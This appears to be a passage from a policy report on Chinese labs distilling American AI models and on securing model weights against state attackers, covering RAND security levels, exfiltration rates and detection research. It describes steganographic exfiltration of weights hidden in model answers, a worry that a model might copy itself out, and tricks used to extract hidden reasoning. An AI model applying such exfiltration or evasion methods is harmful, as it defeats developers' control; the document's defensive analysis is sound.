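American companies had already made many of these accusations in February. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a House committee in a memo, quoted by The News, that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers automatically and had disguised where their requests came from. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name a culprit.

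| Company | What the agencies say it sought | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning, legal and writing tasks, and agentic functions, for its R1 and V3 models | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Software engineering and mathematics, for its Kimi models | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 | Over 13 million |
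| Alibaba | Software engineering and customer service, for Qwen | None reported |
| StepFun | Coding and agentic functions, for Step 4 | None reported |
| Z.AI | Step-by-step reasoning, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | None reported |

Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's published product plans, and that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check these claims, because Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. But OpenAI independently described similar conduct by DeepSeek, and Anthropic said other companies had seen some of the same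 actors on their own systems.

The agencies added that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction. The inference is plausible, since American officials had been complaining publicly for more than a year. But awareness would not mean that Beijing ordered the campaigns, and the agencies did not accuse it of doing so in the advisory.

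### How a model learns from another's answers

To distil a model through its public service, a developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts and saves the answers. It then trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. For a prompt *x* and an answer consisting of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

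Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. The total falls as the student gets better at predicting what the teacher would write. When Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues named the technique in 2015, they trained the student on the probability that the teacher assigned to every possible output. Ordinary customers of a chatbot see only the text, so a student trained on that text learns less from each answer.

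*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how developers can also use the teacher to remove errors from their training data or grade the student's work. Grading matters in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a hard problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. For some tasks, such as translating a large program into another programming language, it takes a capable model to judge whether the student succeeded. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader.

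A model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer, which is why many American developers hide their models' reasoning from customers. DeepSeek worked around this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the security company Xint had found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

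Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's architecture, its training software or the chips that run it. It doesn't transfer the safeguards either, apart from any refusals that the student's owner chooses to train into the student. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude for safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

A Chinese developer can add its own safeguards. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

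The teacher's safeguards also limit what the student can learn. If Fable 5's classifiers block requests to write exploits, few exploits will end up in a distiller's training data. That makes the most dangerous abilities somewhat harder to copy directly, but the student can still learn the general programming and planning skills that hackers use.

### Transfer stations

Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies need an indirect way to get access. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations" that hide the customer's identity. These belong to the same trade as the resellers that Britain's NCSC blamed for supplying hackers.

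According to CNAS, two free Chinese programs manage the accounts used in the trade and divide requests among them. Rented servers, many of them in Hong Kong and Singapore, disguise where the requests come from, and shops on marketplaces such as Taobao sell the access. The leading reseller of Claude had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another service, CloseAI, lists banned accounts as an ordinary operating expense, so closing accounts raises its costs without putting it out of business.

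Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A subscription costs a fixed amount per month, so a team that uses one all day pays much less per answer than it would through the API.

Transfer stations carry ordinary requests for code or translations as well as distillation, and the agencies don't always distinguish between the two. They count MiniMax's use of Claude Code for its own programming as part of its campaign, but an engineer who has Claude fix a bug breaks Anthropic's rules without necessarily copying the model. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into responding as if it were a MiniMax product, which is harder to explain as routine programming. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for others to use and build on.

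### What the answers would cost

The agencies say DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out "the true cost" of data from distillation.

CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning of R1, the stage in which a model imitates good answers. Suppose DeepSeek had bought all those tokens from another company's model. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives a recent Chinese price of $3.48 per million output tokens, for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The other two prices are Anthropic's list prices for models on the agencies' list.

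| Price per million output tokens | Cost of 6.4 billion tokens | Compared with $5.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| $3.48 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | about $22,000 | 0.4% |
| $15 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | $96,000 | 1.7% |
| $75 (Claude Opus 4.1) | $480,000 | 8.6% |

The prompts would add to these sums, and a reseller's discount would reduce them. Even at the highest price, including the data would raise DeepSeek's figure only from $5.6 million to about $6.1 million. DeepSeek stated in its technical report on V3 that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, which probably cost much more than the answers.

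The agencies' objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what American companies spent to build models that could give those answers. DeepSeek would then have paid thousands of dollars for the results of research that cost others hundreds of millions. That is a reasonable complaint about who pays for research, but the American companies' spending is not part of DeepSeek's own training costs.

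Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the exchanges would cost the three companies $2.25 million to $6 million in total, which is cheap compared with a frontier training run of close to $1 billion.

### Dates that do not fit

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out after both releases.

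| American model on the list | Released | Before R1? | Within the stated period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Doubtful |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

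Later versions of DeepSeek's models could explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, so the updated R1 could have been trained on answers from Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August and the final V3.2 in December, and V3.2 could have used answers from every model in the table. But the agencies describe R1 as a model released in early 2025 and say the campaign ended in the middle of that year, so V3.2 can account for the American models only if the stated period is wrong.

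Most likely, someone combined records of DeepSeek's activity over a longer period and attached them to its two best-known models. That would be a careless mistake, though the activity could still have happened. However, most of the list can't be used as evidence about the original R1, whose apparent low cost alarmed Washington. An older observation matters more for that model. In Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Joe Khawam recalls that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

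The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is possible, but Moonshot had less than four weeks of access. Fable 5 was on sale from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and by 23 July Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, was reporting that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation. That is long enough to gather data for the last stage of training, but it can hardly explain most of the abilities of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Dubach, 2026, *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*).

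Anthropic later provided some support for the agencies. ThePrint reports that the company said in September it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

### How much Chinese developers depend on it

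The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development. Scale alone can't establish that, because a company would buy the answers even for a small improvement if they cost less than a few engineers' salaries.

CNAS argues that the volumes are large enough to matter. It divides Lambert's estimate among the three companies and finds that each share exceeds R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large, or about one order of magnitude. The shares were also far from equal, with DeepSeek accounting for less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, that suggests about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning data. But DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies or without being detected, and a small number of well-chosen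 grades or worked solutions can be more useful than a large amount of ordinary text.

Better evidence comes from Chinese researchers. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University as saying that the country's AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also cites limited measurements by Epoch AI in which distillation improved models' scores on particular benchmarks. But CNAS acknowledges that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and nobody outside the companies has the materials to do that.

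Lambert, whose estimate CNAS uses, doubts that distillation is the main explanation. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, he examines a Z.AI model that matched leading American ones on several coding tests. Z.AI built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning with more tasks and more computing power. Saving a chatbot's answers doesn't give a company the software environments used in that training. Lambert also thinks Chinese laboratories look closer to the frontier than they are, because they release models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months.

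His account relies partly on what Z.AI says about itself, and he agrees that Chinese companies could make good use of extracted reasoning. Distillation probably saves them time and some expensive data, particularly in coding, but they could probably build strong models without it. If American companies stopped it completely, the gap between American and Chinese models would probably widen, but nobody has good evidence of how much.

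### Whether distillation is theft

China's Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry accused Washington of a double standard. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". In these reported responses, neither ministry addressed the false accounts, the hardest part of the accusation to defend as normal practice.

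The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately reply to the Associated Press in September. TechInformed reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's accusations.

Fudan University's account argues in more detail against the word "theft". It points out that no clear legal precedent establishes whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the early models Alpaca and Vicuna from the answers of OpenAI's models. The account also mentions Composer 2, a coding model that the American company behind Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 is a poor comparison, because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use.

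The legal argument has some force. A trade secret has to be secret, and a chatbot's maker sells its answers to anyone with an account. Copyright doesn't fit well either, since American law protects only works with a human author. The maker still has the customer's promise not to use the answers to train a competing model, but breaking that promise is normally a breach of contract. Even Just Security, which advocates severe sanctions, says that whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets is a novel question. It also cites an expert who asked Congress to create new criminal laws against distillation, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover it.

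Besides breaching the terms of service, the companies may have broken the law in how they got access. CNAS thinks that using or selling fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or violate American computer crime law. Hidden reasoning is also closer to a trade secret than an ordinary answer is, because the maker keeps it from customers.

A copyright case against Anthropic suggests that the clearest wrong in the Chinese campaigns is the fraud the companies used to gain access, and that the training that followed is harder to call theft. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books to train its models. In June 2025 a court judged the training separately from how Anthropic had obtained the books. It found that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the claims about pirated copies go ahead. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which Fortune (2026) puts at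 around $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works.

### The case for treating it as a security matter

Khawam argues that the government has reason to act whatever the answer to that question. He accepts that American developers' own conduct is open to criticism, but points out that authors can sue them in American courts. He worries that abilities extracted from American models will reach the Chinese military and intelligence services through military-civil fusion, a policy that encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology. He cites dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS adds that a Chinese unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

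This is good evidence that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek. It does not show how much the distilled data added, or whether the unit could have done the same work with a model trained without it. The military could also use American open-weight models without fraud.

Khawam's second argument is that distillation lets Chinese companies benefit from work done on chips that export controls stop them from buying. According to a Federal Reserve analysis he cites, the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14%. But a model that learns mainly from another model tends to remain behind it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point on the day of the advisory, saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." If he is right, distillation only narrows the American lead.

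### American measures and what they cost

On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The next day, the White House promised in a memorandum to share information with AI companies and explore ways to punish foreign distillers. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University.

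The September advisory asks American companies to look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately reach their usage limits, and to share what they find with other developers, cloud companies and resellers of API access. It also asks them to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.

Sharing information would help because a distiller can divide its requests among several providers, so that each sees only part of the pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly began sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum in April. CNAS identifies uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law as one obstacle and cloud companies' promises to customers as another. Amazon, for example, guarantees its cloud customers that it does not share their prompts or a model's answers with the model's maker. CNAS proposes that companies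 exchange coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the text, which would reduce the harm to customers' privacy.

Altering answers is riskier. SecureWorld reports that the agencies suggest giving shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a changed style, without telling the account holder. A different correct solution would do an honest customer little harm, but shallower reasoning could do more. A pharmaceutical company that sends 50,000 similar questions about its data may look much like a distiller. It could then pay full price for worse answers and wouldn't know to complain. By contrast, Anthropic tells the user when Fable 5's classifiers send a request to a weaker model.

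The agencies say companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. Companies can do that for AISI, whose testers cooperate with developers, but not for a covert auditor like GAO. The tactic may also be least effective against its intended targets, because the agencies say Chinese distillers already run systems that check answers for signs of such countermeasures. Few honest customers would think to do that.

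Khawam would add sanctions in stages. The Commerce Department would first restrict exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A presidential order could then stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and full financial sanctions would follow if they continued. The first stage might do little to stop distillation, because export rules may not cover access to a model through an API, a doubt the Fable 5 order also raised.

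The later stages would hurt American and allied businesses that have built products on Chinese models. According to Chen and Li, nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the government not to cut off access to those models. China has promised countermeasures, and Khawam thinks it might restrict exports of critical minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes. He would therefore tell each company in advance what it must do to have the sanctions on it lifted.

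American developers could also make extraction harder without any new law. Lambert mentions recent research in which simple methods exposed frontier models' hidden reasoning, and wonders why the companies have been slower to fix this than to ask the government for help. Fixing it would protect some of the most valuable training data without degrading service, though people could still save ordinary answers.

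## Protecting weights against state attackers

Distillation copies only some of a model's abilities. A state that wants all of them has to take the weights, and its chances of success depend on how well the developer guards them. Most discussion of how well weights are guarded uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff at frontier AI companies, then listed the ways to steal a model, graded the possible thieves and described the protection needed against each grade.

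### RAND's attackers and security levels

The 38 routes to the weights fall into nine categories. Four are familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, breaking the system that checks passwords, and bypassing it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are physical entry, recruiting people, tampering with suppliers' products, attacks specific to AI, and eavesdropping combined with access to isolated networks.

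RAND asked experts how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic security. They gave bribery a 60 to 80% chance of success for organised criminals and more than 80% for a top-priority state operation. They gave planting a job candidate at most a 20% chance for criminals but more than 80% for the strongest states. Eight of the 38 attack routes were probably feasible only for states, so a company that prepares for criminals may not have considered them.

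Each security level describes the protection needed against one grade of attacker, and includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second login check besides the password, access according to job, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; tests by outside experts |
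| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, software that lets staff use the weights without reading them, a programme to detect disloyal staff |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations of leading intelligence services | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Completely isolated networks or special tamper-proof hardware, armed guards, no one alone with the system |

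The upper levels also require independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If an attacker had a 30% chance of beating each layer, 9% of attempts would get through two layers and less than 1% would get through four. Real layers often share staff or suppliers, so more attempts would succeed in practice. Even excellent software security won't stop a bribed technician, so each kind of attack needs its own layers.

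The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough to hold off every attacker, while others thought nothing would much hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the government's security agencies.

### A draft standard for SL5

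Thiergart and colleagues turned part of SL5, RAND's top security level, into a draft standard dated March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier, whose technical group has about 100 members from AI companies, government and data centre operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

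The standard assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, with up to $1 billion to spend and skills well ahead of anything public. It is mainly meant for companies whose models can almost carry out AI research by themselves. Such a company might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so it could afford to keep the model offline. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that a model might try to copy itself out of the building, but they leave specific measures against that for a later version.

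The design has an outer and an inner zone. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers and AI systems running experiments work there. The inner zone consists of *Weight Enclaves*, which hold the protected models and the machines that need to read their weights. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and nobody can program there interactively. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

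The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold top-level intelligence. They are shielded against radio signals and contain no wireless devices. They have no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one person at a time, and two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside.

Some of the most important details are still missing. Thiergart and colleagues do not say how low the limit on outgoing data should be. They don't know whether suitable AI chips will exist in time, or whether encryption can protect a long-distance link between sites against a state attacker. If it can't, staff may have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives any assurance, and it probably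 gives little to a government that has to rely on the result.

### Which attacks the defences stop

Keeping fewer copies of the weights, one of the cheaper measures, stops a thief from finding one that nobody is guarding. Reducing the number of people with access protects against bribery, threats and stolen passwords. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance per year of helping a thief, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63% with 1,000 people and 5% with 50.

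At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. Up to 50 could work with them freely on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on a server that limits its output. Some of the experts thought the weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. SL3's restricted software partly resolves this dispute, because a researcher who can run the model without reading its weights is much less useful to a spy.

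An isolated network stops hackers who work over the internet, which includes most of the world's hackers, but not anything that a person carries in. RAND cites reports that Stuxnet reached Iran's nuclear facilities with the help of hacked suppliers and a mole. Isolated computers also emit radio waves and sounds, and their power use varies as they work. Someone nearby can sometimes recover data from these signals, which shielded rooms are meant to prevent. The signals usually carry little data, so they are a more practical way to steal an encryption key than a terabyte of weights, but a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights may need only the key.

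Weights are routinely encrypted in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them, and an intruder who controls the server can then read them. *Confidential computing* decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the chip, which the rest of the server cannot read. It protects against a hacked operating system, a dishonest administrator and, if the chips also encrypt their links, a tap on the cables between them. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was the best next step for protecting weights.

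Today's chips offer only part of this protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim to resist physical attack. A compromised server might also leak the weights by combining permitted operations that are each harmless alone. Fixing these problems means redesigning the chips, so companies need to persuade manufacturers to make the changes years in advance.

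Vetting is meant to keep out planted candidates and to spot employees whom a foreign service could pressure. The SL5 draft divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with interviews of the applicant and referees at the top two and restrictions on what people in the most sensitive jobs may do after they leave. Monitoring continues after hiring, and some evidence supports this. RAND cites a Pentagon study of employees convicted of taking data, in which colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand in almost 40% of cases.

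Loyal employees can be a danger too, because a recruiter need not admit to working for a foreign state. RAND describes how spies adapt their story to the target. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to want to slow it down, and one who wants more openness might help a supposed campaigner for transparency. A background check will not reveal this kind of weakness. Private companies also can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues expect privacy laws in California and Illinois to complicate monitoring, and they expect difficulty finding equivalent checks for foreign staff.

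Supply-chain checks guard against hidden changes in the equipment and software a company buys. At SL3, RAND expects any supplier who could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself. The SL5 draft adds X-rays and electrical tests of critical hardware, and two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. These measures are much harder to apply to AI chips, because few companies make them and nobody can inspect all the circuits in one. The draft also treats training data as part of the supply chain, because an attacker could plant text in it that changes how the model behaves. According to the draft, no current method reliably detects such text when a capable state has written it.

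### Why public service is the hard part

All of these measures suit a model that few people use. A commercial model serves millions of strangers, so its developer runs copies on many servers, many of them in other companies' data centres, and keeps a connection open for queries and responses. RAND doubted in 2024 that standard cloud services could meet SL4.

The conflict is clearest in limits on outgoing data. At SL4, RAND suggests using hardware to keep each protected site's yearly output below about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. If a token is four bytes and each customer receives 50 tokens a second, the site could serve eight customers at a time. The company could open more sites, but each would need its own copy of the weights and its own connection, which would undo much of the benefit.

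The SL5 draft avoids the problem by allowing no publicly accessible systems on the protected network. That makes it a standard for unreleased models and models that a company never sells. If a company later sells access to a model, it has to put a copy of the weights somewhere less secure, and a thief can target that copy instead. The standard could still help in the months before release, when a stolen model is worth most.

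RAND proposed a different solution, based on the sealed devices that banks and internet authorities use to guard encryption keys. The weights would stay inside a tamper-proof box with no way to output them. The box could do limited further training, and it would still have to output answers to prompts. The researchers expected every public copy at SL5 to run in such a box, and thought this would be far more robust than their other proposals. In 2024 they knew of no existing version, and it was unclear how thousands of boxes would share the work of a large model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also argues for such hardware and adds that countries could use it to check one another's promises about where a model runs.

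### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The case for limiting outgoing data rests on simple arithmetic. If a model has *N* parameters of *b* bytes each, and a thief needs a fraction *f* of them and can send out *R* bytes an hour in total, the theft takes

T = N × b × f ÷ R

hours. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. (Some, such as Kimi K3, are larger.) An ordinary fast connection of one gigabit a second carries 450 gigabytes an hour, so the whole model leaves in about 2.2 hours, and a thief who starts at midnight could finish before the morning shift. With a cap of one gigabyte an hour, the same theft takes 1,000 hours, or about 42 days.

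A thief does not necessarily need all 1,000 gigabytes, which makes that improvement smaller. Models still work fairly well when each parameter is rounded to four bits, half a byte, which halves the data. Many large models also have separate parts, called experts, only some of which handle any given token. RAND warns that as little as a quarter of such a model might give a thief dangerous abilities.

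| What the thief takes | Data | No cap, 1 gigabit a second | Cap of 1 gigabyte an hour | Ten outlets, each with that cap | RAND's 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at one byte per parameter | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 42 days | 4.2 days | 20 years |
| Everything, at four bits | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 21 days | 2.1 days | 10 years |
| A quarter, at four bits | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 5.2 days | 12.5 hours | 2.5 years |

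A cap of a gigabyte an hour therefore protects the weights for between half a day and six weeks. RAND advises companies setting a cap to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size, and preferably less. For this model, that means 100 gigabytes, which would take about four days to steal at that rate.

The number of servers that can send data out matters as much as the cap on each one. A thief who controls 10,000 servers can steal one terabyte of weights by sending only 100 megabytes from each. This takes less than a second at full speed and six minutes under a cap of one gigabyte an hour per server. A cap therefore does little to prevent theft unless it limits the total data leaving the building.

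Some of RAND's suggested limits look generous for a model of this size. For SL3, RAND suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher for at most 50 accounts, or 50 gigabytes in total. For SL5, it would let up to the same amount leave an isolated network each month. At either level, a thief who could use the whole allowance would have 125 gigabytes in two and a half months. This should be difficult at SL5, where several people must approve everything that leaves. At SL3, a hacker who took over all the accounts at once might manage it, although automated checks for unusual traffic could well catch the theft before it finished.

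The experts argued heatedly about caps on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to ordinary work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views seem right for different systems. A research server needs to send out little more than charts and test scores, so a tight cap barely disrupts work and adds years to the time needed to steal the weights over the network. On a public service, a cap low enough to protect the weights would also stop the service. Caps also can't prevent an insider from carrying the weights out on a fingernail-sized memory card, which can hold a terabyte.

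### Data hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls a server might send out the weights hidden in the server's normal answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this method and a way to detect it. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

Sending the weights as long strings of numbers would be easy to notice, so a careful thief would use *steganography*, which hides a message inside something that looks innocent. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next word and picks one at random. The thief replaces the random choice with one that encodes a piece of the weights. The answer still reads naturally, and filters that look for strange text probably won't flag it. The thief then collects the answers from the outside and decodes them.

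The defence works because a computer's random choices are determined by a starting number called a seed. If the company records the seed, a separate server can repeat the calculation and see which word the model should have chosen. Small rounding differences between chips cause a few mismatches even when nothing is wrong, so the researchers measured how often these occur. A server that keeps choosing words a normal run would almost never produce is either faulty or compromised. Checking a finished answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the chip can process all its words at once.

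On an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues cut the hidden data that could get past their checks to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with false alarms in under 1% of cases. If a service sends out a terabyte of answers a day, a thief who could fill all of that traffic would have a one-terabyte model in about a day. The checks would raise that to more than 200 days for a thief trying to avoid detection.

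The reductions in the table apply here too. At five gigabytes a day, stealing a quarter of the model at four bits would take 25 days, which gives defenders much less time than 200. The method also depends on the intruder not controlling the checking servers, and the researchers did not test it on any model close to frontier size. It still looks like the most promising defence for public services, because it doesn't limit how many customers they can serve.

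A company looking for a very slow leak might test its traffic every day for a year, which creates 365 chances of a false alarm. If it makes the test less sensitive to compensate, it may miss a real leak. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this problem with statistical tests that stay reliable however often the defender checks the results.

### Where the laboratories stand

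On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below RAND's SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. At either level, the companies could probably keep out most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

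Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating, since outsiders cannot see many of the SL3 measures, such as limits on who can copy the weights. Reuters could not verify the report.

But Anthropic had already conceded, in an August risk report that Faisal cites, that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, or beyond. It described skilled insiders, and states using chains of unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protections. It added that no frontier developer had good enough security for such models, though it was investing heavily to get there. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminals, so the exclusion of skilled insiders suggests that Anthropic had not fully reached that level either.

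RAND's later study of research secrets suggests that most frontier developers may already take the measures in the lower security levels, which are close to normal good practice. Anthropic's rule that several employees must approve access to its most sensitive weights matches one of the controls in SL3. But the models became valuable to states faster than the companies moved up the security levels. On the evidence of December 2026, the two best-known American developers have not quite reached even Hendrycks and colleagues' modest goal of stopping terrorists and insiders but not China.

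### What stronger security costs

RAND gives staff numbers but no prices. SL3 needs a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, and SL4 needs about 100 people, at least ten of whom have real experience of state hackers. If each cost $500,000 a year, 100 specialists would cost $50 million a year, a twentieth of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Shielded buildings and redesigned chips would add far more. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies' security spending does not match what they say about the risks. She thought the government should require them to do more.

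Slower research may be harder for a company to accept. Much of the software researchers use for debugging or for studying a model's internals gives them full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the review that SL4 requires, because it depends on so many other programs. Changes to the code that guards the weights would have to wait at least a day so that several people could examine them. Under the SL5 draft, training one model across several sites might become impossible or require couriers to carry drives between buildings every day. Some of these restrictions would also slow safety research.

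A rough calculation shows when stronger security is worth slower research. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its rivals and would lose the whole lead if someone stole its best model. If security slowed its research by 10%, it would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. The security would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of theft by at least 30 percentage points. If the slowdown were only 2%, a reduction of six points would be enough. This calculation includes only the company's lead, not the harm a foreign state might do with the model, so a government that cares about that harm would want more security than the company would choose.

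The cheapest measures should therefore come first: fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access and tight caps on research servers. These remove many easy routes to theft without much effect on most researchers' work. RAND likewise advises companies to finish one security level before spending heavily on the next, except on measures that take years to build.

### Whether delay is enough

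Many security specialists think that no system in daily use can withstand a determined state. RAND partly agrees. It found no way to protect an internet-connected system from such an attacker with ordinary products and methods. A leading intelligence service can keep trying until it succeeds once. It already has trained agents and a stock of undisclosed software flaws, so each additional operation costs it much less than outsiders tend to assume.

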